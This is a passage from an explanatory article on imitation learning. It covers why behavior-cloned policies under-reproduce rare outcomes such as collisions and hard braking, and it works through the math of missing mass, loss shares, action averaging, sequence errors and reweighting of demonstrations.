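# Why imitation policies miss rare outcomes, and how choosing where to collect demonstrations is meant to help

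## What is being imitated, and what is a rare outcome?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a simulated car or a game-playing program, learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Uncommon events like collisions, emergency stops and dropped objects appear in few or none of the recordings, so the agent tends to handle them least reliably. One proposed remedy is to make further recordings in situations where these events are more likely. Whether this works depends on what the agent should copy and what counts as having copied it.

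*Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (Shah, DeCastro and colleagues, 2023) introduces its version of the remedy with a hypothetical student driver practicing in a simulator. The researchers want a computer model of this particular student, to find out how and when the student makes errors. The model should drive no better than the student, so if the student runs into another car in some circumstance, the model should too. But a hesitant student who keeps well away from other cars leaves almost no record of what happens when one of them suddenly cuts in.

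### The basic terms

The student in this example is the *expert*, which in imitation learning means whoever or whatever the learner copies, skilled or not. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, counts human operators, scripted controllers and previously trained programs among the possible experts. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for a car means its own position and speed and those of the cars in view. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and an *imitation policy*, or imitator, is one that a program has learned from an expert. An *episode* is a single run from start to finish. A *demonstration* is an episode in which the expert acts while the system records each state and the action the expert took there.

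*Behavior cloning* turns demonstrations into a policy by ordinary supervised learning. It pools the recorded pairs of state and action, $(s_1, a_1)$ to $(s_M, a_M)$, and searches for the policy parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the policy's output in state $s_j$ and $\ell$ is a penalty for departing from the expert's action. For a steering angle or a pedal position the usual penalty is the squared difference. For a choice among separate actions, such as chess moves, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's choice. Every recorded moment has the same weight, $1/M$, and nothing in the formula refers to how the episode ended.

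Santana says behavior cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, and lists the faithful copying of a demonstrator's overshoots and hesitations among the reasons cloned policies perform badly. With the student driver, the goal is to copy the hesitations, so reproducing them counts as a success even though the loss is the same.

The training data contains only states the expert visited. When the policy drives, a small error puts the car in a slightly different state, where the recordings give less guidance and the next error is likely to be larger. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts is called *covariate shift*. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, likewise describes how errors compound once policies cloned from human driving leave the driver's states. The standard response is *DAgger* (dataset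 aggregation). The policy acts, and the expert then supplies the action the expert would have taken in each state the policy visited. The policy retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

Shah and colleagues also vary the *environment condition*, the settings under which an episode runs, which DAgger usually takes as fixed. Their test scene is a four-way intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator. The settings are the side from which a second car arrives, its distance from the intersection, its speed limits, whether it turns or goes straight, and how far back the learner's own car starts. They write an episode as $\xi_\pi(e) = d(\pi, e)$, where $e$ is the condition, $\pi$ the policy in control and $d$ the simulator, and they assume that the same policy under the same condition always produces the same episode. *Uniform sampling* draws conditions evenly over their allowed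 ranges. *Targeted collection* uses evidence of what the policy gets wrong or has not yet seen to choose the conditions for new demonstrations.

An *outcome* is a class of episodes that share a description of what happened. Shah and colleagues build their outcomes from yes-or-no properties, such as whether the car collided, whether it came to a complete halt, and whether it braked harder than 40 percent of its maximum. Three such properties have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and every episode belongs to exactly one of them. Two of these outcomes are "collided and braked hard without halting" and "crossed without colliding, halting, or braking hard."

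The classes are coarse, so a scraped bumper and a head-on crash both count as collisions. An outcome also does not identify its cause. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a robot gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record shows a missed grasp, but the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late.

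Rarity also depends on how outcomes are defined and how conditions are sampled. When Shah and colleagues raised the threshold for abrupt braking from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of the expert's episodes that crossed it fell from just under 30 percent to just over 20 percent. At 0.5 it was below 10 percent, even though the driving had not changed. A rare outcome need not be a failure, since a hard stop that prevents a crash can be as uncommon as the crash.

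### Four measures that come apart

*Average action error* is the mean difference between the policy's action and the expert's, usually over recorded states held back from training. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require running the policy in the environment. *Task success* is the share of episodes in which the policy, when in control, completes the task, such as crossing an intersection safely. *Outcome match rate* is how often the expert and the policy reach the same outcome when run under the same environment condition, counted either over all episodes or only over those in which the expert reached a particular outcome. *Outcome frequency* is the share of all episodes that end in a given outcome, regardless of the environment condition.

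An invented example shows how far errors in commands and differences in outcomes can diverge. A student crosses an intersection under 100 different conditions and collides in 10 of them. Three imitators face the same 100 conditions. Each of the student's episodes has 450 recorded moments, and the pedal command runs from 0 to 1. In each episode where an imitator's outcome differs from the student's, its command is off by 0.5 at ten of those moments. At all other moments, in every episode, it is off by 0.01.

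| | Faithful imitator | Misplaced imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collide | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the student collides | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Only the imitator collides | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Neither collides | 88 | 81 | 90 |
| Average action error | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Task success (no collision) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Collision frequency | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Match rate, all episodes | 96% | 82% | 90% |
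| Match rate, student's collisions | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The misplaced imitator has a low action error and the right number of collisions, but nine of them occur in episodes where the student crossed safely. Its large mistakes barely raise the action error because they occupy only 180 of 45,000 recorded moments. The match rate over all episodes is not much help either. Most episodes are safe crossings, so the cautious imitator, which never collides, scores well above the misplaced one. Only the match rate on the student's own collisions reveals the failures of both imitators.

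The arithmetic is general. Suppose the expert reaches an outcome in a share $p$ of episodes, the imitator matches a share $m$ of those, and it reaches the outcome wrongly in a share $f$ of the others. Its outcome frequency is then

$$q = pm + (1-p)f.$$

Misses and false alarms cancel whenever $(1-p)f = p(1-m)$, and $q$ equals $p$ however small $m$ may be.

The misplaced imitator may be a better copy than its counts suggest. Two drivers would produce the same counts on average if each collided at random in one episode out of ten. If the student's collisions were random in that way, even a perfect copy would match only 10 percent of them, and more data would not help. Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming a deterministic simulator. If the student is a human who may act differently on a second attempt, an imitator can fairly be expected to match the student only as often as the student's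 second attempt matches the first.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of driving networks, measured their steering error on recorded data and then let them drive in the CARLA simulator. Steering error correlated only weakly with driving performance, and networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. This is partly because errors that vary randomly from moment to moment make a car wobble around the right path, while a steady bias of the same average size takes it off the road.

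More recent planners have the same problem. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes without letting the model continue driving. A planner named DrivoR scored 93.7, and the paper's own system scored 88.5. When the models had to drive through 433 reconstructed scenes, DrivoR scored zero in 217 of them and the paper's system scored zero in about 35, though the paper's system had the advantage of training in the same simulator on other scenes. Action error is still somewhat useful. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested four imitation policies on a low-cost robot arm. Error on held-out data predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, but it agreed well with success among the trials in which the policy got started.

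Task success gives little information about which failures occur. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested learned simulators as substitutes for running robot policies in their reference environment. For the simulator that best tracked the reference success rates, the correlation with the reference was 0.597 for overall success, but 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures.

Two models can predict human chess moves with nearly equal accuracy and still differ in how often they make a rare blunder. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) trained two networks to predict human moves, one with access to the players' clocks and one without. The top choice of the network with the clock matched the human move in 56.2 percent of positions, compared with 55.5 percent for the network without it. When players had almost no time left, they blundered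 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for the network with the clock and 9.5 percent for the network without it. These rates don't show how often a network blunders in the same positions as the person.

Simulated students can match real students on average while often differing from them on individual questions. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict how 7,200 real students would answer 24 science questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The simulated students got 38.4 percent right on average and the real ones 39.4 percent. But question by question, the simulated student and the real one were both right or both wrong in only 63 percent of cases. Two unrelated sets of answers with those averages would agree about 52 percent of the time. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*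 (2026) found the same effect in simulated office routines. On all 13 of its distributional measures, simulations were closer to reality after averaging over people than they were person by person.

### Three reasons to care about rare outcomes

The right measure depends on what the imitator is for. A model of the student driver, like the chess and classroom models, is meant to reproduce a person faithfully, including the person's mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu mention practice opponents, coaching tools and cheat detection as uses for human-like chess programs, and an imitator that makes too few mistakes is poorly suited to all of them. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports that a chess imitator trained on 117 million games still systematically underpredicts blunders. Ordinary similarity scores can even reward an imitator for leaving out mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026), which simulates language learners,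 warns that a fluent, correct essay may share more words with a learner's error-filled original than a simulation that reproduces the errors does. The match rate on each outcome is the natural test for an imitator meant to model a person.

The aim is different for a robot or an automated car that has to cope with rare situations. Its designers want it to imitate a skilled expert, but they lack demonstrations of that expert recovering from a skid or picking up a dropped object. They don't want it to copy collisions, so they would prefer the cautious imitator in the table. *Mulligan* (2026) pursues this aim by concentrating data collection on the starting states from which a robot policy fails. Task success is the right test here. It gives the same result as the match rate only if the expert succeeds under every condition, because matching the expert then means succeeding.

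Developers test automated vehicles among simulated drivers, so the simulated traffic needs accidents at a realistic rate. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) observed that older hand-written driver models mostly produce smooth, collision-free driving. Such traffic makes any vehicle look safe. *RADE* (2025) measures crash frequency as the share of simulated episodes that contain a crash, while *TeraSim* (2025) divides the number of crashes by the distance driven. *TeraSim* also argues that predefined scenarios cannot yield a trustworthy crash rate, because they do not occur in the proportions of real traffic.

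Even here, matching the crash frequency is not quite enough. The misplaced imitator has the right crash rate over its 100 conditions, but if a vehicle under test avoids the conditions that are dangerous in reality, the simulation won't show the benefit, because the simulated crashes happen in other conditions.

In the sense that matters most for the student driver, an imitator *under-reproduces* an outcome when its match rate on that outcome is low, meaning that it does not collide under many of the conditions where the student does. It can still produce too many or too few collisions in total, depending on whether its false collisions, which occur where the student does not collide, outnumber the ones it misses.

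## Why does an imitator miss outcomes that its demonstrations rarely contain?

An imitator can miss a rare outcome because the demonstrations never contain it, or because so few moments show it that they barely affect training. It can also miss the outcome by blending two incompatible actions into one that the expert never takes, or by making small errors in a sequence where every step matters. These causes often occur together, but collecting more demonstrations of the same kind fixes some of them much faster than others.

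### Outcomes that never appear in the data

If an outcome has probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent, then $N$ recorded episodes all lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$. An outcome that occurs once in 100 episodes is absent from 200 of them with probability $0.99^{200}$, or 13 percent, and one that occurs once in 500 is absent with probability $0.998^{200}$, or 67 percent. Even a single example gives an imitator little to learn from, and the chance that 200 episodes contain at most one is 40 percent for the more common outcome and 94 percent for the rarer one. A 95 percent chance of at least one example requires 299 episodes for the more common outcome and 1,497 for the rarer one, or roughly $3/p$.

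The probability $p$ depends on both the expert and the environment conditions. Suppose the student driver collides in 1 percent of conditions drawn uniformly, but in 10 percent of conditions where another car cuts in. The chance that 200 recordings of cut-ins contain no collision is below one in a billion.

A policy's ignorance also depends on how much probability belongs to all the unseen situations together. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use a standard measure of this, the *missing mass*: the total probability of situations that never occur in the data. If situation $x$ has probability $\nu(x)$, the expected missing mass after $N$ independent draws is

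$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,\big(1-\nu(x)\big)^N.$$

Each term multiplies the probability of a situation by the chance that the data lacks it. Common situations add almost nothing because they are almost never absent. A very rare situation is almost always absent, but it has little probability to add. The term is largest at $\nu(x) = 1/(N+1)$, where it is at most $4/(9N)$. With 200 draws the values are:

| Probability of the situation | Chance that 200 draws lack it | Contribution to expected missing mass |
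|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.134 | 0.00134 |
| 0.005 | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| 0.002 | 0.670 | 0.00134 |
| 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.00010 |

The peak near $1/N$ applies to individual situations. A thousand different situations with probability 0.0001 each together have a probability of 0.1, and 200 draws miss nearly all of it. More data also moves the peak, so with 2,000 draws the situations that contribute most each have a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

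Rajaraman and colleagues use the missing mass to bound the error of behavior cloning. They assume a finite number of states, $|S|$, and episodes of $H$ steps. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner has $N$ demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Behavior cloning copies the expert's action in every state that the demonstrations contain at that step, so its mistakes along the expert's path occur only in states they don't contain at that step. The expected probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake, averaged over steps, is at most $4|S|/(9N)$.

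The remaining step is to work out what a mistake costs. In the simplest case, where each step carries the same risk, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner never recovers, it loses at most the $H-t+1$ rewards that remain. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; H^2\varepsilon \;\lesssim\; \frac{|S|H^2}{N},$$

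where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. With 100 states, 50 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the imitator loses at most about 11 of a possible 50 units of reward. Twice as many demonstrations would halve that bound, while episodes twice as long would raise it to 44 out of 100.

In the worst case, no method does better by more than a constant factor, even one that can query the expert while it acts. In the example that proves this, any action other than the expert's leads to a state with no further reward. All but two of the states have a starting probability of exactly $1/(N+1)$, the value at which a state contributes most to the missing mass.

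Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps limit the consequences of a mistake. Given the exact transition probabilities, Rajaraman and colleagues' method has a loss bound that grows as $H^{3/2}$ instead of $H^2$. But even then, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $|S|H/N$, because a perfect simulator can't be used to find out what the expert would do in a state where the expert was never recorded.

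Access to a simulator can sometimes help a learner choose the right action in states missing from the demonstrations. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the expert's action always leads back to the same group of states, only some of which appear in the data. A learner trained to match how often the expert visited each state will choose that action even in an unseen state, because it leads back to states in the data. Behavior cloning has no training signal that favors the action there. But matching recorded frequencies also reproduces their sampling error. If an outcome with a true rate of 1 in 500 happens to occur once in 200 demonstrations, the learner's target frequency is two and a half times the true rate.

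These bounds concern average reward, and they constrain the frequency of a particular rare outcome only loosely. The reward is arbitrary, so it can be 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 otherwise, which makes the average reward equal to the collision frequency. The imitator's collision frequency then differs from the student's by at most the probability that the imitator ever leaves the student's path, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. Suppose there is enough data to bring that probability down to 1 percent, which would be an excellent result. If the student collides in 0.2 percent of episodes, an imitator that never collides still satisfies the bound.

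The analysis is pessimistic in treating every state as unrelated to the others. A neural network extends what it has learned to similar states. If the student brakes late for cars from the left, a network may predict late braking for cars from the right without having seen an example of it. But in a state unlike any in the recordings, the network has to extrapolate from ordinary driving, which may be a poor guide to what the student does just before a crash.

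### A small share of the loss

Some rare behavior is in the data and the imitator still learns it badly. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, explain this by splitting the training loss into parts. Suppose the $M$ recorded pairs of state and action fall into several behaviors, each in its own region of states, with $M_i$ pairs in the set $D_i$ for behavior $i$. Then

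$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_j=\sum_i \frac{M_i}{M}\left(\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j\in D_i}\ell_j\right)=\sum_i \rho_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the penalty at moment $j$, $L_i$ is the average penalty on behavior $i$, and $\rho_i = M_i/M$ is that behavior's share of the data. Parekh and colleagues write the penalty as a divergence between action distributions, but the algebra is the same for any penalty that training averages over moments. If a behavior makes up 1 percent of the data, reducing its average penalty lowers the total loss by only one hundredth as much.

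The share is a fraction of moments, so a brief outcome's share is even smaller than the fraction of episodes that contain it. If each episode has 450 moments, and one episode in 100 contains 10 moments of hard braking, the share of hard braking is 1 in 4,500.

Parekh and colleagues work out the effect for a very simple policy whose average action is $\theta s$, where $s$ is the state and $\theta$ is a single adjustable number. The expert uses a different number $\theta_i$ for each behavior. If the states have the same average squared size in every region, the best single number is

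$$\theta=\sum_i \rho_i\,\theta_i .$$

If 95 percent of the data comes from a behavior where $\theta_i=0$ and 5 percent from one where $\theta_i=1$, the policy learns 0.05, which is close to the common behavior and nearly useless for the rare one. This result depends on the policy having only one adjustable number, which it must use for both behaviors.

A neural network can treat the behaviors differently, and Parekh and colleagues make a weaker claim for that case. None of the terms $\rho_i L_i$ is negative, so the loss $L_i$ on behavior $i$ can't exceed $L/\rho_i$. When the total loss is 0.01, a behavior with half the data has a loss of at most 0.02, while one with 1 percent of the data could have a loss as high as 1. These limits allow the loss on the rare behavior to be much higher, but they don't show that it will be.

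The experiments compared balanced and unbalanced sets of demonstrations in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm. A trained controller supplied demonstrations of two tasks. In the picking task, the arm had to lift a red block from the left, middle or right of the table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. Each unbalanced dataset had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the other two, so the total stayed at 63. In the opening task, the arm had to open a drawer if a lamp was on and move a slider if it was off. The balanced dataset had 15 demonstrations of each action, and the unbalanced ones had 10 of one and 20 of the other.

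Parekh and colleagues trained and tested each policy ten times and measured success over 100 attempts. In all five comparisons, the behavior with fewer demonstrations succeeded significantly less often than it did with balanced data. The $t$ statistics, which compare a difference with its random variation, were −2.6, −2.3 and −2.9 for the three block positions, −3.7 for the slider and −6.7 for the drawer.

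Performance fell even though these imbalances are mild; a behavior that makes up a seventh of the demonstrations is common compared with most collisions. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the share, because cutting 21 demonstrations to 9 also removes examples of where the block can lie. Repeating the scarce demonstrations until the shares were equal gave results statistically indistinguishable from balanced data in four of the five cases, which suggests that the low share caused much of the problem in those cases. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often obstructs the arm and more varied examples seem necessary.

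A small share does no harm if the policy can fit every behavior, training continues until it does, and each behavior has enough varied examples for the fit to hold in new states. The total loss then approaches zero, and so does $L/\rho_i$, however small $\rho_i$ is. The finite-state learner of Rajaraman and colleagues is the extreme case, since it copies the demonstrated behavior just as exactly whether a state occurs once or a thousand times.

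A behavior's share of the data matters when the policy lacks the capacity to fit every behavior, when conflicting or noisy actions keep the loss above zero, or when training stops early. Stopping early can have a large effect even when the policy has enough capacity. Suppose two behaviors have 99 and 1 percent of the data, each has its own parameter, and training uses plain gradient descent on the squared error. The error in each parameter shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its behavior's share. When the error on the common behavior has fallen to a millionth of its starting value, the error on the rare one is still at 87 percent. The loss curve looks almost flat by then, so an engineer could easily conclude that training is complete.

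### Averages of incompatible actions

An expert may respond to the same observation in different ways. If a driver facing an obstacle swerves left ($-1$) half the time and right ($+1$) half the time, the expected squared error of a prediction $a$ is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$. The policy drives straight into the obstacle, an action that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. More data does not help, because the average is exactly what squared error rewards.

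*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policy had to output a complete path from one image. A policy trained to predict a single path produced an invalid average of the routes and never succeeded on any of the four tasks. It also never succeeded with a real surgical robot that had learned two ways of grasping tissue.

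Averaging obscures a rare action even more than it distorts two common ones. Suppose that, in moments that look alike to the policy, a driver brakes at 80 percent of the maximum one time in twenty and otherwise does not brake. A policy that minimizes squared error will brake at 4 percent every time. That is far below the 40 percent that Shah and colleagues count as abrupt, so the imitator never reproduces the driver's hard stops, even though its average error is only about 8 percent of maximum braking.

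This conflict arises only if the same observation can precede different actions. If the expert is deterministic and the policy's inputs include everything the expert responds to, the conflict never arises, although a policy that varies too smoothly may still blend the actions of neighboring states. The conflict is more likely with human drivers, because their actions also depend on things that cameras don't record, such as a moment of distraction.

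Several kinds of policy can represent alternatives without averaging them, and Gao and colleagues survey the main ones:

- Behavior Transformers sort actions into groups, predict a group and then add a continuous correction.
- Implicit behavioral cloning learns a function that scores actions and searches for one with a good score.
- Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions, and flow-matching policies move noise toward an action along a learned path.

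Datres and colleagues also study latent-variable policies, which draw a hidden code at random and decode it into an action. A chess program that gives each legal move its own probability needs no special method to avoid averaging. All of these policies must choose actions at random to reproduce a rare one. A program that always plays its most probable move will never play a move that it correctly gives a 5 percent chance.

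A policy that can represent several alternative actions can still lose some of them in training. Latent-variable policies are trained with a penalty on the information that the hidden code carries about the action. Datres and colleagues show that the alternatives disappear if this penalty is too strong, and they calculate that the default setting of one widely used method is probably strong enough to cause this. Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into actions, and if that conversion is smooth, some noise must produce actions that fall between two well-separated ones. In the two tasks with 16 routes, one such policy covered all the routes in one task and 15 in the other, but it succeeded only 47 and 41 percent of the time, respectively.

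Sparse data is a further obstacle, as Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Their artificial expert chose evenly among four kinds of valid action. They trained diffusion policies on 1,000 recorded actions, with one action at each of 1,000 observations, ten at each of 100, or a hundred at each of ten. At the observations in its training data, the policy with one action per observation had memorized that action, and all its valid choices were of one kind. Drawing 100 actions from it instead of 10 hardly helped. The policy with a hundred actions per observation spread its choices evenly over the four kinds. With 100,000 recorded actions, this difference disappeared because the policy with one action per observation could combine evidence from neighboring observations, but few datasets are that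 dense around a near-collision.

It is unclear how much averaging contributes to the problems in ordinary robot learning. Datres and colleagues estimated that a typical state in five standard simulated benchmarks has between 1.01 and 1.23 distinct ways to continue, and policies that predict a single action were competitive there. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies on 28 benchmarks and attributed the advantage of diffusion and flow policies mainly to the combination of adding noise in training and computing the action in several supervised steps.

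Neither result settles the question for rare outcomes. The estimates of Datres and colleagues are averages over a whole dataset, so a fork at one state in 100 would add only about 0.01. They also leave out any alternative with less than 2.5 percent of the probability, which would include a rare emergency maneuver.

Even a policy that represents both swerves correctly has to keep to one of them. Gao and colleagues point out that it may switch partway through, and a car that chooses "left" at one moment and "right" at the next ends up going straight. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated driving. A basic diffusion policy could express conflicting decisions to turn left or right, but it could be inconsistent in complex city driving when it wasn't given a route.

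### Errors along a sequence

Some outcomes require many correct steps in a row. If an outcome needs $k$ steps and the imitator gets each one right independently with probability $q$, it reproduces the whole sequence with probability $q^k$.

Suppose the student driver narrowly avoids a collision by releasing the accelerator, braking in time and holding the brake, and that this takes 20 consecutive correct commands. An imitator that gets each command right 99 percent of the time completes the sequence in $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent, of attempts. If unfamiliar states reduce its accuracy to 90 percent, it completes only 12 percent. To match the student nine times out of ten, it would need to be right 99.5 percent of the time in the states where it has the least data. The problem would not be visible in an average over all driving. If the sequence occurs in one episode out of 100, and an episode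 has 450 moments, the drop from 99 to 90 percent lowers overall accuracy by 0.004 percentage points.

The formula is a rough guide, and most of its simplifications make it too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster, so an imitator gets some episodes entirely right and others badly wrong. In the extreme case where all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the match rate is $q$ rather than $q^k$. A brief error may also be harmless, because each outcome covers a broad range of behavior. For example, many slightly different stops avoid the same collision. Policies that predict a short series of actions at once make fewer separate decisions, which Datres and colleagues note reduces errors in execution.

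The value of $k$ also differs greatly between outcomes. The student's narrow escape may take 20 well-timed commands, while a crash may take one failure to look. An imitator could therefore copy the student's crashes more reliably than the narrow escapes, even if the demonstrations contain equal numbers of both.

As long as every step so far has been right, the imitator is still in states that the expert would visit, and $q$ is its accuracy there. Covariate shift therefore does not affect $q^k$, but it determines what happens after the first error. The imitator may drift back toward the expert's path, or it may crash under a condition where the student crossed safely.

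### What maximum likelihood guarantees

The $H^2$ in the bound for behavior cloning is a worst case, and it depends on the learner storing a separate action for every state at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (2024) analyzes training with the logarithmic loss, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. For a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the learned policy satisfies

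$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the imitator's distribution over whole episodes is from the expert's. The episode length $H$ does not appear. It returns through $|\Pi|$ if the policy has a separate entry for every step, because the number of possible policies then grows exponentially with $H$. A network that uses the same parameters at every step need not pay that price.

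The guarantee is still loose for rare outcomes. With a million candidate policies, 200 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.17. An imitator that behaves like the expert, except that it never produces an outcome of probability $p$, is at a distance of about $p$ from the expert. It can therefore satisfy the bound and still omit an outcome that occurs in one episode out of six.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask more directly whether a model gives enough probability to what its training data could contain. They study language models, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. For a driver, $x$ would be an environment condition and $y$ the course of an episode. The true distribution is $\pi$, the learned one is $\hat\pi$, and their *coverage profile* is

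$$\mathrm{Cov}_R(\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge R\right].$$

This is the probability that the model under-weights a response drawn from the true distribution by a factor of $R$ or more. Low values are good, despite the name. It matters to language-model developers because they often draw many responses and keep the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value at $R$ is necessary and sufficient for this method to work with about $R$ draws.

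Their main theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the candidate models. For $R \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}_R(\hat\pi)\lesssim \frac{1}{\log R}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal N(\alpha)}{N}+\alpha\right\}+\frac{\log \mathcal N(c\log R)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ measures the richness of the model class. It is the number of representative models needed for every model in the class to be within $\alpha$ of one of them in log-probability. The first part of the bound shrinks as $R$ grows, so severe under-weighting is rarer than mild under-weighting. The second part accounts for missing mass. It uses a much coarser count of models but is not divided by $\log R$. Chen and colleagues show that for maximum likelihood, neither part can be removed in general.

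The proof uses the fact that under-weighting a recorded response by a factor of $R$ lowers a model's log-likelihood by about $\log R$ compared with the true distribution. A model that under-weights many recorded responses this way cannot have the highest likelihood, so maximum likelihood excludes it. This reduction occurs only for responses that are in the data.

A single yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ shows what this means for rare events. If the outcome never occurs in the $N$ samples, its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of error for probability models, is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only $p$ because the model under-weights nothing else. Chen and colleagues present this as good news, which it is for the model's overall quality, but not for someone who cares about the rare outcome. With $p=0.002$ and 200 demonstrations,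 about two datasets in three produce a model that has excellent coverage but assigns the outcome zero probability.

The theorem is more encouraging for long sequences. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with one parameter in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence can grow in proportion to sequence length, whichever member of the family the learner chooses. Coverage for the same kind of model is nearly independent of length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training rose with length, but the coverage profile did not. The divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success when the model had many attempts.

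The way a model is trained can weaken these guarantees. The theorem applies to the exact maximum-likelihood model, but developers use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. For a single pass over the data with a constant step size, Chen and colleagues construct a case in which under-coverage grows with sequence length. Some prompts produce such large gradients that the step size must be small, and the model then learns too slowly from the other prompts. Dividing each batch's gradient by approximately its magnitude removes the dependence on sequence length.

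Good coverage is also a much weaker property than a high match rate. Suppose the student always crashes the same way under a certain condition. An imitator that gives this crash a probability of 2 percent covers it at $R=100$, and a developer who can draw 100 episodes will probably see it. But any single run has only a 2 percent chance of reproducing the crash. The theory also assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use. For a driver, that would mean the same mix of environment conditions. If the mix changes, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change.

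One response is to stop the model from treating unseen actions as impossible. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that standard behavior cloning can fail to cover the demonstrator's actions. It proposes training the policy on the range of behavior that remains plausible given the demonstrations, and shows that this restores coverage without making the initial policy perform worse. In the yes-or-no example, someone who first considers every value of $p$ equally likely and then sees 200 episodes without the outcome should give it a probability of 1 in 202 in the next episode. That is about two and a half times the true rate of 1 in 500, but unlike an estimate of zero, it leaves the outcome possible. However, those 200 episodes don't show which conditions produce the outcome, so an imitator that spreads this probability over all conditions will seldom collide where the student does.

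## Can reweighting the existing demonstrations solve the problem?

The easiest remedy uses only the demonstrations a developer already has. The developer can multiply the loss on rare examples or sample them more often during training. Both methods have the same effect on average, because each replaces a rare behavior's natural share of the loss, $\rho_i$, with a larger one.

A common rule for choosing the shares comes from image classification, where *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) compared several versions of it. Applied to robot tasks, it draws from task $j$, which has $n_j$ demonstrations, with probability

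$$p_j=\frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}, \qquad 0\le q\le 1.$$

Every demonstration is equally likely to be drawn at $q=1$, while every task is equally likely to be drawn at $q=0$. If a dataset has one task with 46 demonstrations and another with 5, the common task gets 90 percent of the draws at $q=1$, 75 percent at $q=0.5$ and 50 percent at $q=0$.

The middle value is a common compromise. *GreenWAM* (2026), a robot model trained on many datasets, uses square-root sampling for most of its data. With proportional sampling, four families of data would have supplied more than half of all examples, while uniform sampling would have repeated the smallest datasets many times.

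### Ten robot tasks with 46 to 5 demonstrations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested the rule on ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. The most common task, moving a black bowl onto a plate, had 46 demonstrations, and the rarest, putting a wine bottle on a rack, had 5. The other eight had 28, 19, 15, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy was miniVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

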